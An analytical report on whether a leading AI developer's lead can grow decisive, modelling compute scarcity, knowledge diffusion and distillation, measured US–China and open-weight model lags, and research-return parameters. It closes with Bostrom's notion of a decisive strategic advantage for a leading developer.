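When Cunningham and colleagues apply their condition to a single firm, they assume that it can buy more chips and data without raising prices much. A leader that wants a large share of the world's chips cannot assume this. If it triples its research spending and input prices rise by 50%, its research effort only doubles. If the price of chips rises by 1% for every 1% more chips the leader buys, the threshold for the money loop doubles. With a return to research of 1, a doubling of effective training compute would then have to double the leader's revenue to reach the threshold.

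Rising prices slow the leader, but they don't necessarily help the follower. If both pay the same price, a leader that spends three times as much still gets three times as many chips. When supply is fixed, every extra chip the leader buys leaves one fewer for everyone else.

#### Suppliers with other customers

The leader's orders can help its rivals if suppliers spend the money on new factories or better chips and then sell those chips to anyone. A chipmaker with many customers has good reason to do this because it doesn't want to depend on one buyer. A supplier without close competitors can also charge the leader more, which leaves the leader less to reinvest, or wait for the follower to become a customer.

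The leader can try to prevent this by paying in advance for exclusive capacity, designing its own chips or buying suppliers. This is easier for data centres, which many firms can build, than for the machines that make advanced chips, which very few firms supply. Hardware is therefore a strong barrier to rivals only if the leader can control its supply as well as pay for it.

#### Construction delays

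In Sytsma's model, income starts adding hardware immediately, but fabs take years to build. If hardware arrived three years after the income that paid for it, the gaps in the example with a μ of 0.1 would double in 19 years instead of 14. The delay slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it, because the condition for divergence stays the same.

Building new factories is therefore a slow way for the leader to get more chips in either case. A leader a few months ahead would have to rent existing chips or outbid others for them, and its rivals can respond just as quickly.

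#### Subsidies for the follower

Developers can also fund hardware with money from outside AI. Sytsma cites global spending on cloud infrastructure of about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output. If a follower's spending were a similar share of its economy, its government could triple that spending by adding 0.8% of national output.

In the same example, suppose the leader has twice the follower's hardware and 2.5 times its technology. The follower can stop the gap from growing if a subsidy makes its hardware grow about 6 percentage points a year faster than its income would otherwise allow. That is small compared with the growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which more than doubles each year. If the leader has ten times the hardware and about 20 times the technology, the subsidy has to add 19 points, and the follower has a much smaller economy to pay for it.

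#### Acting against the leader

Sytsma also simulated attempts to slow the leader down once its income was five times the follower's. The stronger package, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to expand. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases driven by reinvestment or deployment, but in only 6% of those with self-reinforcing technology. A package that limited the leader's sales to other countries prevented such a gap in 14% and 0.6% of those cases, respectively.

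Part of this contrast comes from how Sytsma defined the packages. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04, which is too little to make most of the positive values negative. The result for reinvestment is more informative because denial weakens several links in that loop at once. That result still depends on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can cut off the leader's supplies. The follower could do that only if it or an ally controlled something the leader could not quickly replace, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

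## How followers learn from the leader, and the gaps observed so far

A follower that cannot match the leader's chips can still copy its ideas. Copying limits a lead because a follower has more left to copy the further behind it is. A follower that is years behind can skip many failed experiments and go straight to methods that work, while one just behind the leader has to discover most of what it needs. The limit is tighter when the leader's knowledge reaches followers more easily, which the leader can partly control.

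### How knowledge gets out

Researchers can rebuild a rival's method from a paper, or from a finished product and a few hints. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several developers built their own versions within months, and some used several times less training compute. A leader can stop publishing, but once it sells a product, rivals know the method works. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it.

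Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A leader can slow this by paying more and by limiting who knows what, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce non-compete contracts. Junior researchers at these two companies earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI points out that researchers also move from developers with little compute to those with a lot, so staff moves do not clearly favour followers.

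Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A leader can stop followers from learning from its models this way by keeping the parameters secret, but it then has to protect them from theft, which would give a follower the whole model. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so leaders can learn from them too.

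Followers probably gain most from the leader's own service, because they can ask the leader's model millions of questions and train their own model on the answers. This is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into another model.

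Distillation works less well for broad knowledge, especially in small models. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on a graduate-level science test. On these tests, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

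The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. It wants to penalize developers that do this. Leading developers can also hide their models' reasoning, block suspicious accounts or withhold their best models.

### An equation for catching up

Gan combines a follower's own research and its copying in one equation:

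dF_B/dt = own research + δ·(F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, on a scale where 0 means AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 means AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Copying closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader. The follower's own research speeds up as its chips and AI improve.

In Gan's main scenario, δ is 10.6% and the follower starts six months behind, a gap of 0.058 on the capability scale. In the first month, copying therefore adds about 0.0062 and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so copying provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

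If the leader halts, the follower catches up quickly at first and then more slowly, because less and less remains to copy. If its own research continued at a constant speed a, closing a gap G would take

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. With the starting values, this is about 16 months. The follower's own research accelerates, however, which shortens the wait to 12 months, or twice the calendar lag.

The same equation limits how far behind a follower can fall while the leader keeps progressing. If the leader progresses at a constant speed and the follower only copies, doing no research of its own, the gap grows until copying closes as much each month as the leader adds. The follower is then 1/δ months behind, or 9.4 months in Gan's scenario. A faster leader does not lengthen this lag, because it also creates more to copy.

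But the gap ratio can still grow. If the equation applies to the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, a lag of 9.4 months means a ratio of 2.4 when the leader's efficiency triples each year, and about 14 when it grows thirtyfold a year. Copying limits the lag and scarce inputs limit how far the leader advances during it, so a lead stays small in both time and ratio only if both limits are tight.

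Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives a similar result for national incomes. If AI eventually raises annual growth by 16 percentage points and reaches a poorer country ten years late, that country's income ends up at a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This proportional gap widens while growth accelerates, then stays constant.

#### How far to trust the 81%

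Gan describes these inputs as illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the copying rate to fit them. The 81% is therefore the value that makes the two numbers consistent in the model, and nobody has measured it. In a simpler version where the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

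The scenario also implies a very weak follower. At equal capability, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which in Gan's model corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would run at about a third of the leader's speed. That speed falls between those of two variants in which copying provides 61% and 41% of initial progress, and the follower catches up with a halted leader in 9.1 and 7.6 months, respectively. A follower that relies less on copying is a more serious rival because its progress does not slow as it nears the leader.

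The copying rate is just as uncertain. At 10.6% a month, a gap halves in about six and a half months, but even at the fastest rate in Sytsma's RAND simulations, halving it takes more than two years. In Gan's scenario, halving the copying rate extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months. Better security could therefore protect a lead about as well as restricting the follower's chips, if either were achievable at that scale.

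### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, one of the two researchers who estimated σ for AI companies, questions whether self-improvement would secure a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to build GPT-7, which helps to build GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

This would matter most while only the leader has automated its research. In the earlier example, the leader automates six months before the follower. If the follower could instead rent the leader's AI after three months and immediately reach the same speed ceiling, the peak gap ratio would fall from 2.7 to 2.0 with a ceiling of 5.7, and from 12 to 7.7 with a ceiling of 32.

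Renting GPT-8 would not give the follower OpenAI's training methods or the chips to use them. The follower would have to work out how to build a model as good as GPT-8 before it could build a better one. GPT-8 might help with that, but the follower would still need chips to run experiments. When thinking is abundant and experiments are scarce, access to the leader's AI removes the follower's disadvantage in thinking but not in chips.

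A leader can also keep its best models for its own research and sell weaker ones, or sell only narrow products. It could limit how much outsiders run its models, since automated research takes a lot of computing power. But a leader that withholds its best model gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips, its rivals may offer customers something better, and the model can still be stolen.

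### Measured gaps

Most published estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it depends on the follower's future compute, talent and help from AI.

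Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This rule favors followers, because an open-weight model can count as having caught up even if its estimated score is lower. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

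The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as examiners do when candidates take different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills on short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks.

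Two other estimates use different tests. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated lags from 17 June scores on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports on hacking and on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May | Open-weight models, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 or 6 months |
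| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, all areas | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

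The measured lag depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* compares lags based on the Epoch Capabilities Index with those based on Artificial Analysis scores, and finds that the two curves diverge. A lag can also be short even when the difference in scores is large. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the leading model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

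Open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap is about seven months of progress. Under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion of index points into training compute, the gap is equivalent to 3.4 times as much compute. That figure reflects both better algorithms and bigger training runs, so it does not measure the gap in algorithmic efficiency alone.

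#### Is the gap closing?

The measurements show no steady trend. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, and by slightly more in early 2026. In hacking, UK AISI's July result was shorter than the lag of six to 10 months it had measured before, which suggested that followers were gaining, but Epoch AI's October estimate was back within the earlier range, at six to seven months.

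The gap changes partly because of when models are released. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which followers approach the best model just as the leader releases a new one. On its combined score for four benchmarks, Meta's Llama-2 scored only about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier and had since introduced o1.

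Some observers expect the gap to widen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that it may already be widening, because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

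### Crowding at the frontier

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies many developers at once, using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked one shrank by 53%. The gaps to the 20th and 50th shrank by 61% and 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold over the same period, so the gaps did not shrink just because the same companies released more models.

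In an analysis of new model releases from 12 developers, for every additional 10 points a developer had trailed its best rival in a category, its score there improved by 4.8 points more. This held after adjusting for the overall strength of each developer's models, and measurement noise alone did not explain it. Developers still kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's models, for example, were consistently weaker in the English category than their overall ratings would predict.

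This looks like the copying term in Gan's equation, since progress rises with the size of the gap. But Raman and colleagues propose a model without copying. In their model, returns diminish, so a developer that is behind in a category can still improve there using few resources, and competition gives it a reason to. They do not claim to have shown what caused the convergence.

### What the convergence could mean

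Saturated tests explain some of the difference between estimates of the gap. When the best models score close to 100%, a follower can match them without having equal ability. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 in all three mathematics contests. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but eight months behind on CAISI's wider set.

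Similarly, in July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, ten weeks after Dario Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. If saturation caused most of the convergence, lags measured on new, difficult and unpublished tests would be longer and not shrink over time. Repeating the Arena analysis on only the hardest prompts would be an easy partial check.

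Unreleased models could hide a larger lead. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own immediately, the lag between their release dates understates the leader's real lead by three months. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. To correct for it, evaluators would have to date each model from the end of its training and test unreleased models too.

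Scarce inputs alone would probably have produced a much larger gap than the observed one. The earlier formula for the lag without diffusion puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's experimental compute almost two and a half years behind if both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year. Z.ai had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025, yet GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the frontier in CAISI's tests. The formula is only a rough guide to a period when people still did most of the research, but even the 14-month lag calculated earlier for a threefold difference in experimental compute is more than twice the lag CAISI found.

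Distillation could account for much of the compute a follower saves in matching a leader's older model. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the performance of GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a seventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, ordinary progress between the two releases would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.2. The remaining factor of three is about what Epoch AI expects from distillation. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the upper end of the estimates, ordinary progress explains most of the saving without any distillation.

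To test whether scarce inputs hold back a leader, researchers would need to know how much AI labour and experimental compute each developer uses. They could then check whether a leader that adds only AI labour gets a smaller speedup from each addition, and whether developers with similar chips converge even when they cannot copy each other.

The crackdown on distillation could test whether copying has kept followers close to the leaders. If it has, followers should fall further behind once leaders cut off access to their models' outputs. However, Ahmed reports that Chinese developers face export controls at the same time, so a longer lag in China could reflect a shortage of chips instead. Followers outside China, such as the French developer Mistral, can buy chips freely. If they also fell further behind after losing access, that would be much better evidence that copying had kept them close.

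## How strong the limits must be to keep a lead small

Scarce inputs can keep a lead finite but still leave it large. "Small" could mean a gap ratio of 3, 10 or 100. At equal training compute, these ratios equal leads of about 7, 15 and 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, so these leads amount to roughly six months, one year and two years of progress.

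Whether a leader stays below such a limit depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, the return to research r, the leader's advantage in experimental compute, and its head start. A compute advantage produces a lasting lead, while a head start produces a lead that peaks when the follower automates its research and then shrinks if σ is below 1 and the two have equal chips.

The calculations below use the same growth law as before. They assume that both developers have the same σ and r, that no knowledge passes between them, that neither reinvests its revenue in extra chips, and that better algorithms don't let the same chips run more experiments. Copying would make the ratios smaller, while reinvestment and more experiments per chip would make them larger.

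### The lead that lasts

If σ is below 1 and thinking is abundant, the gap ratio ends up equal to the ratio of the two developers' experimental compute, raised to the power r. The table applies this to developers whose stocks of experimental compute are fixed or grow at the same rate.

| Leader's advantage in experimental compute | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 3 | 27 |
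| 10 times | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |

σ does not appear in the table because it cancels out of the ratio. With a tenfold compute advantage and an r of 3, the leader ends up 1,000 times as efficient as the follower however low σ is. Strong bottlenecks would make that gap take longer to develop, but they wouldn't reduce it.

The table also shows how much more compute a leader can have before its lead exceeds a chosen limit. If r is 1, the leader's compute advantage must be less than threefold to keep the ratio below 3, less than tenfold to keep it below 10, and less than a hundredfold to keep it below 100. If r is 3, the advantage must be less than 1.4-fold, 2.2-fold and 4.6-fold respectively.

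Compute advantages also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years at those rates would multiply the ratio of Anthropic's budget to OpenAI's by 2.4. If the ratio of their experimental compute changed by the same factor, the long-run gap ratio would change by a factor of 2.4 at an r of 1 and 13 at an r of 3.

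### Where the estimates of r fall

Cunningham and colleagues get their rough estimate of 1 by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research effort. That effort includes compute, so the estimate can go into the table without adjustment.

Their method makes the table's middle row easy to interpret. If research effort triples every year, having three times the compute is equivalent to one year's growth in effort, so the long-run gap ratio equals one year's growth in efficiency. The ratio is 3 (r = 1) if efficiency triples each year and 10 (r = 2.1) if it grows tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

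Two newer papers find faster growth in efficiency than earlier work did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) still calls its results broadly consistent with that work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds growth of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would put r between 2.5 and 3.7. But it tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Their developers can learn from those who reached that level earlier, so some of the gain may come from copying rather than research.

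Other estimates start from particular fields of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for solvers of logical satisfiability problems. After allowing for AI becoming more capable as well as cheaper, they arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose results Tadepalli compares with others, estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

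Papers may be a poor measure of effort at a frontier company. Tadepalli also reports a measure from Ho and Whitfill that combines OpenAI's staff and computing budget and grows about 3.2-fold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, r would be 0.95, half of Ho and Whitfill's estimate from papers.

#### Counting compute twice

Some published values of r already include a deduction for scarce experiments. The tables here account for that scarcity separately, so using a reduced value would count it twice and make the lead look too small.

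Eth and Davidson, for example, lower their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 if the stock of chips stops growing. The original range is the better one to use here, although part of the reduction may be justified. When hardware keeps growing, researchers can look for easy discoveries at each new scale. Fixed hardware would remove that source of progress, which would lower r itself.

Forethought's later estimate of 1.2, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is easier to misread. They start with 1.4 for image recognition, double it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware would stay fixed, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have declined by 2030.

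Their 1.2 also includes AI labour's share of a half, so the value for the tables is 2.4. At that value, a leader with three times the experimental compute would reach a ratio of 14. Using 1.2 by mistake would give 3.7. Even 2.4 is debatable, because the explicit deduction for experimental compute only lowered the estimate from 4 to 3. Reversing only that deduction gives an r of about 1.6 and a ratio of 5.8.

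| Estimate | Published value (range) | r to use here | Long-run ratio with 3 times the compute | With 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 1.26 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.89 | 8.0 | 78 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 2.4 | 14 | 250 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 3–81 | 10–10,000 |

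If the leader has three times the follower's experimental compute, its lead stays below a ratio of 10 for most of the central values. If it has ten times as much, its lead stays below 100 for most of them, but the ranges are wide enough to allow ratios in the thousands.

### The lead at its peak

The next table shows the ratio for developers with equal chips when the follower automates its research 3, 6 or 12 months after the leader.

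It assumes that the developers start level, with efficiency tripling each year, and that thinking and experiments have equal weights. Automation immediately multiplies the leader's thinking by 900, the figure in Forethought's definition of full automation, and the leader's thinking then grows with its efficiency. The follower gets no help from AI until it automates. Experimental compute stays fixed, and doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress (λ is 1).

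| σ | 3 months, r = 1 | 6 months, r = 1 | 12 months, r = 1 | 6 months, r = 0.5 | 6 months, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.83 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 31 |
| 0.91 | 6.4 | 12 | 21 | 3.7 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 21 | 55 | 150 | 6.0 | unlimited |

With a six-month head start and an r of 1, the lead stays below 3 for σ up to about 0.76, below 10 for σ up to just under 0.9, and below 100 even at a σ of 1. If r is 3 instead, σ must be below about 0.67 to keep the lead under 3, 0.78 to keep it under 10, and 0.87 to keep it under 100.

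The model breaks down in the last entry, where σ is 1 and r is 3, because the leader's efficiency becomes infinite within ten weeks. Real software would approach some physical limit first, so the entry shows only that scarce experiments would not stop the leader. The 1,200 above it also depends on software having that much room to improve.

Forethought considers values of σ from 0.83 to 1 most likely. In that range, if r is 1, a six-month head start produces a temporary lead that peaks between 5.3 and 55. A bottleneck of this strength is too weak to keep the lead below 3, though the lead could still stay below 10.

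A leader may have extra chips as well as a head start. If σ is 0.71 and r is 1, a leader with three times the experimental compute from the moment it automates has a six-month peak of 5.9 instead of 2.4. After the follower automates, the ratio falls toward 3 instead of 1.

### Two calibrations of the feedback loop

Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli both estimate whether AI research can accelerate by itself. Neither models two developers, but their results are still relevant to leads because the ratio between two equally equipped developers on the same path grows only while progress accelerates.

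#### Research productivity per index point

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold, which adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. When r is 1, the next 2.7-fold improvement comes sooner than the last only if those 6.5 points raise research effort more than 2.7-fold. That gives Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about a 15% increase in research effort per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which implies 9% per point. At that rate, the same gain in efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.8-fold. The reported speed-up would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, partly because human labour covers only some of the work in research.

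At 9%, two equally equipped developers would converge, but the feedback would still magnify a difference in resources. If each point kept adding 9%, a leader with three times the follower's chips and staff would end up 12 times as efficient, compared with 3 times without feedback. At 12% a point, the ratio would be about 150, and at slightly more than 15% it would have no limit. Failing the test therefore doesn't guarantee a small lead. But if thinking and experiments are complements, the gain per point will fall as thinking becomes abundant, and the ratio will move back toward 3.

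Budgets offer a second way to estimate the same number. Cunningham and colleagues show that the gain per point should equal the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that compares the effect of smarter researchers with that of more researchers. Older studies estimate that factor at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, AI researchers would have to take up just over half of the research budget to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Developers probably still spend much less than half on them. However, the factor comes from two separate studies that tested different tasks and models.

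#### Acceleration in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must exceed 1 for acceleration to occur. For efficiency, he divides the growth in the work AI can do per unit of compute (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold a year). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability return measures how fast AI takes over tasks that only people can do now. To estimate it, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

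Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and only the return on capability did in another 37%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that growth range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

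Knowing σ would remove only 2%, but scarce experiments could still matter. Tadepalli's σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, he never draws a value above 0.83, and his model leaves out experimental compute.

For the same reason, the 49% applies to leads only if developers never run short of experiments. Even then, the other 51% of draws don't all imply small leads. When efficiency is the binding constraint and its return, r, is below 1, the model's long-run efficiency ratio equals the leader's chip advantage raised to the power r/(1 − r). A leader with three times the chips reaches a ratio of 3 if r is 0.5, but almost 20,000 if r is 0.9, though only after a very long time. If experiments are scarce and σ is below 1, the much smaller ratios in the first table apply instead.

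#### Several developers at once

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers whose discoveries can spread between them. In the model, improvements amplify themselves if the strength of a developer's feedback loop, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder, is above 1. More money or staff speeds up research but doesn't change this ratio.

In one scenario, the leading laboratory starts with a ratio of exactly 1, its rivals start below 1, and little knowledge passes between them, so their capabilities gradually diverge. In another, every developer is below 1, but strong exchange between them pushes the group above it. The numbers are illustrative, but the scenarios show why industry-wide estimates of r may not apply to one company. Some of the measured return may come from other developers' ideas, so a leader that cut itself off might have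 a lower r than the industry. An acceleration that depends on exchange also need not widen anyone's lead.

Burtsev's model also limits how fast a small lead can grow. If the feedback ratio is 2 and each development cycle takes six months, the logarithm of the gap ratio can at most quadruple in a year, however many chips the leader has. A gap ratio of 1.1 could therefore grow to at most about 1.5 in that year.

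### Which numbers matter most

The return to research, r, matters most to the size of a lasting lead. Raising r from 1 to 3 cubes the ratio, whatever the compute advantage, and the plausible values of r cover at least that range. An r below 1 also keeps the gap finite at any σ, even if gains from better algorithms carry over fully to experimental compute, and no other single parameter does this.

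For the temporary peak, σ matters more. With a six-month head start and an r of 1, increasing σ from 0.5 to 1 raises the peak from 1.4 to 55. At a σ of 0.83, increasing r from 0.5 to 3 raises the peak from 2.6 to 31. Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 12 has a smaller effect, and at a σ of 0.71 it less than doubles the peak.

The peak depends heavily on the weight on experiments, which usually gets too little attention. In the six-month example with a σ of 0.71 and an r of 1, the peak is 5.2 with a weight of a third, 2.4 with a half and 1.6 with two-thirds. Developers' budgets suggest a weight nearer two-thirds, which favours a smaller lead.

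#### Small changes near a σ of 1

The long-run answer can flip when σ is close to 1. Which change in σ flips it depends on r. For two equally equipped developers with equal weights:

- If r is below 1, they converge at any σ.
- If r is between 1 and 2, they converge at a σ of 1 or less, but their ratio can grow without limit if σ is even slightly higher.
- If r is above 2, they converge at any σ below 1, but their ratio can grow without limit at a σ of exactly 1.

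Giving experiments a weight of two-thirds raises the boundary from 2 to 3. Forethought's r of 2.4 falls between those values, so the result for it reverses.

This flip takes time to affect an actual lead. After a six-month head start at an r of 1, the peak rises without a sudden jump, from 12 at a σ of 0.91 to 22 at 0.95 and 55 at 1. Growth can switch from speeding up to slowing down much sooner. With equal weights and an r of 2.4, a leader with 900 times as much thinking starts slowing down as soon as it automates if σ is below about 0.95. If σ is 1, it keeps speeding up until software nears its limits.

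No existing measurement of σ is precise enough to distinguish these cases. Whitfill and Wu's estimate that adjusts for better algorithms is 0.89, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 1.13. For a six-month head start with an r of 1, the peak would be 1.9 at the low end of that interval and well above 55 at the high end.

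## Whether a bounded lead can still be decisive

Scarce inputs may limit a leader to 3, 10 or 100 times a follower's algorithmic efficiency. Whether that lead is enough to dominate the follower depends on what the leader tries to do with it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient to enable the leader "to achieve complete world domination". A leader that could dominate the world but chooses not to still has this advantage. The definition doesn't specify how the leader would achieve domination, and a lead that is large enough for one method may be far too small for another.

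A leader passes a military test if it could defeat or disarm all its rivals, even if they allied, with losses it would accept. It passes an economic test if it could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Forethought points out that a country could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. RAND's definition of decisive economic advantage is weaker, requiring only that economic feedback widen the lead beyond the follower's power to restore balance. A leader passes a political test if it could take control of the institutions that would otherwise restrain it. This test matters most for a company, because it has no army of its own but might gain one by capturing a government.

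The economic test is hard to pass while AI does only part of the work. Suppose American AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which was a third of the economy in the earlier example, and no other country had any AI. Under the weak-link formula with a σ of 0.5, American output would rise to 1.5 times its current level, and its share of world output would go from a quarter to a third. With a σ of 0.75, output would rise to 3.4 times its current level and the share would reach 53%, just above the 50% that Forethought thinks a country needs to outgrow the rest of the world. A finite lead would raise output and share by less, unless the leader was also the first to automate physical work.

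### What the ratios mean in models

Cunningham and colleagues convert a gap ratio into a lead of 6.5 × ln(gap ratio) points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A ratio of 4 gives 9 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table lists other pairs of OpenAI models with scores about as far apart, based on Epoch AI data.

| Gap ratio | Lead in index points | Models about as far apart | Time between releases |
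|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | 9 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 8.5 months |
| 12 | 16 | o1 and GPT-5.5 | 16 months |
| 27 | 21 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 15 months |
| 100 | 30 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 | 23 months |
| 1,000 | 45 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5 | 34 months |

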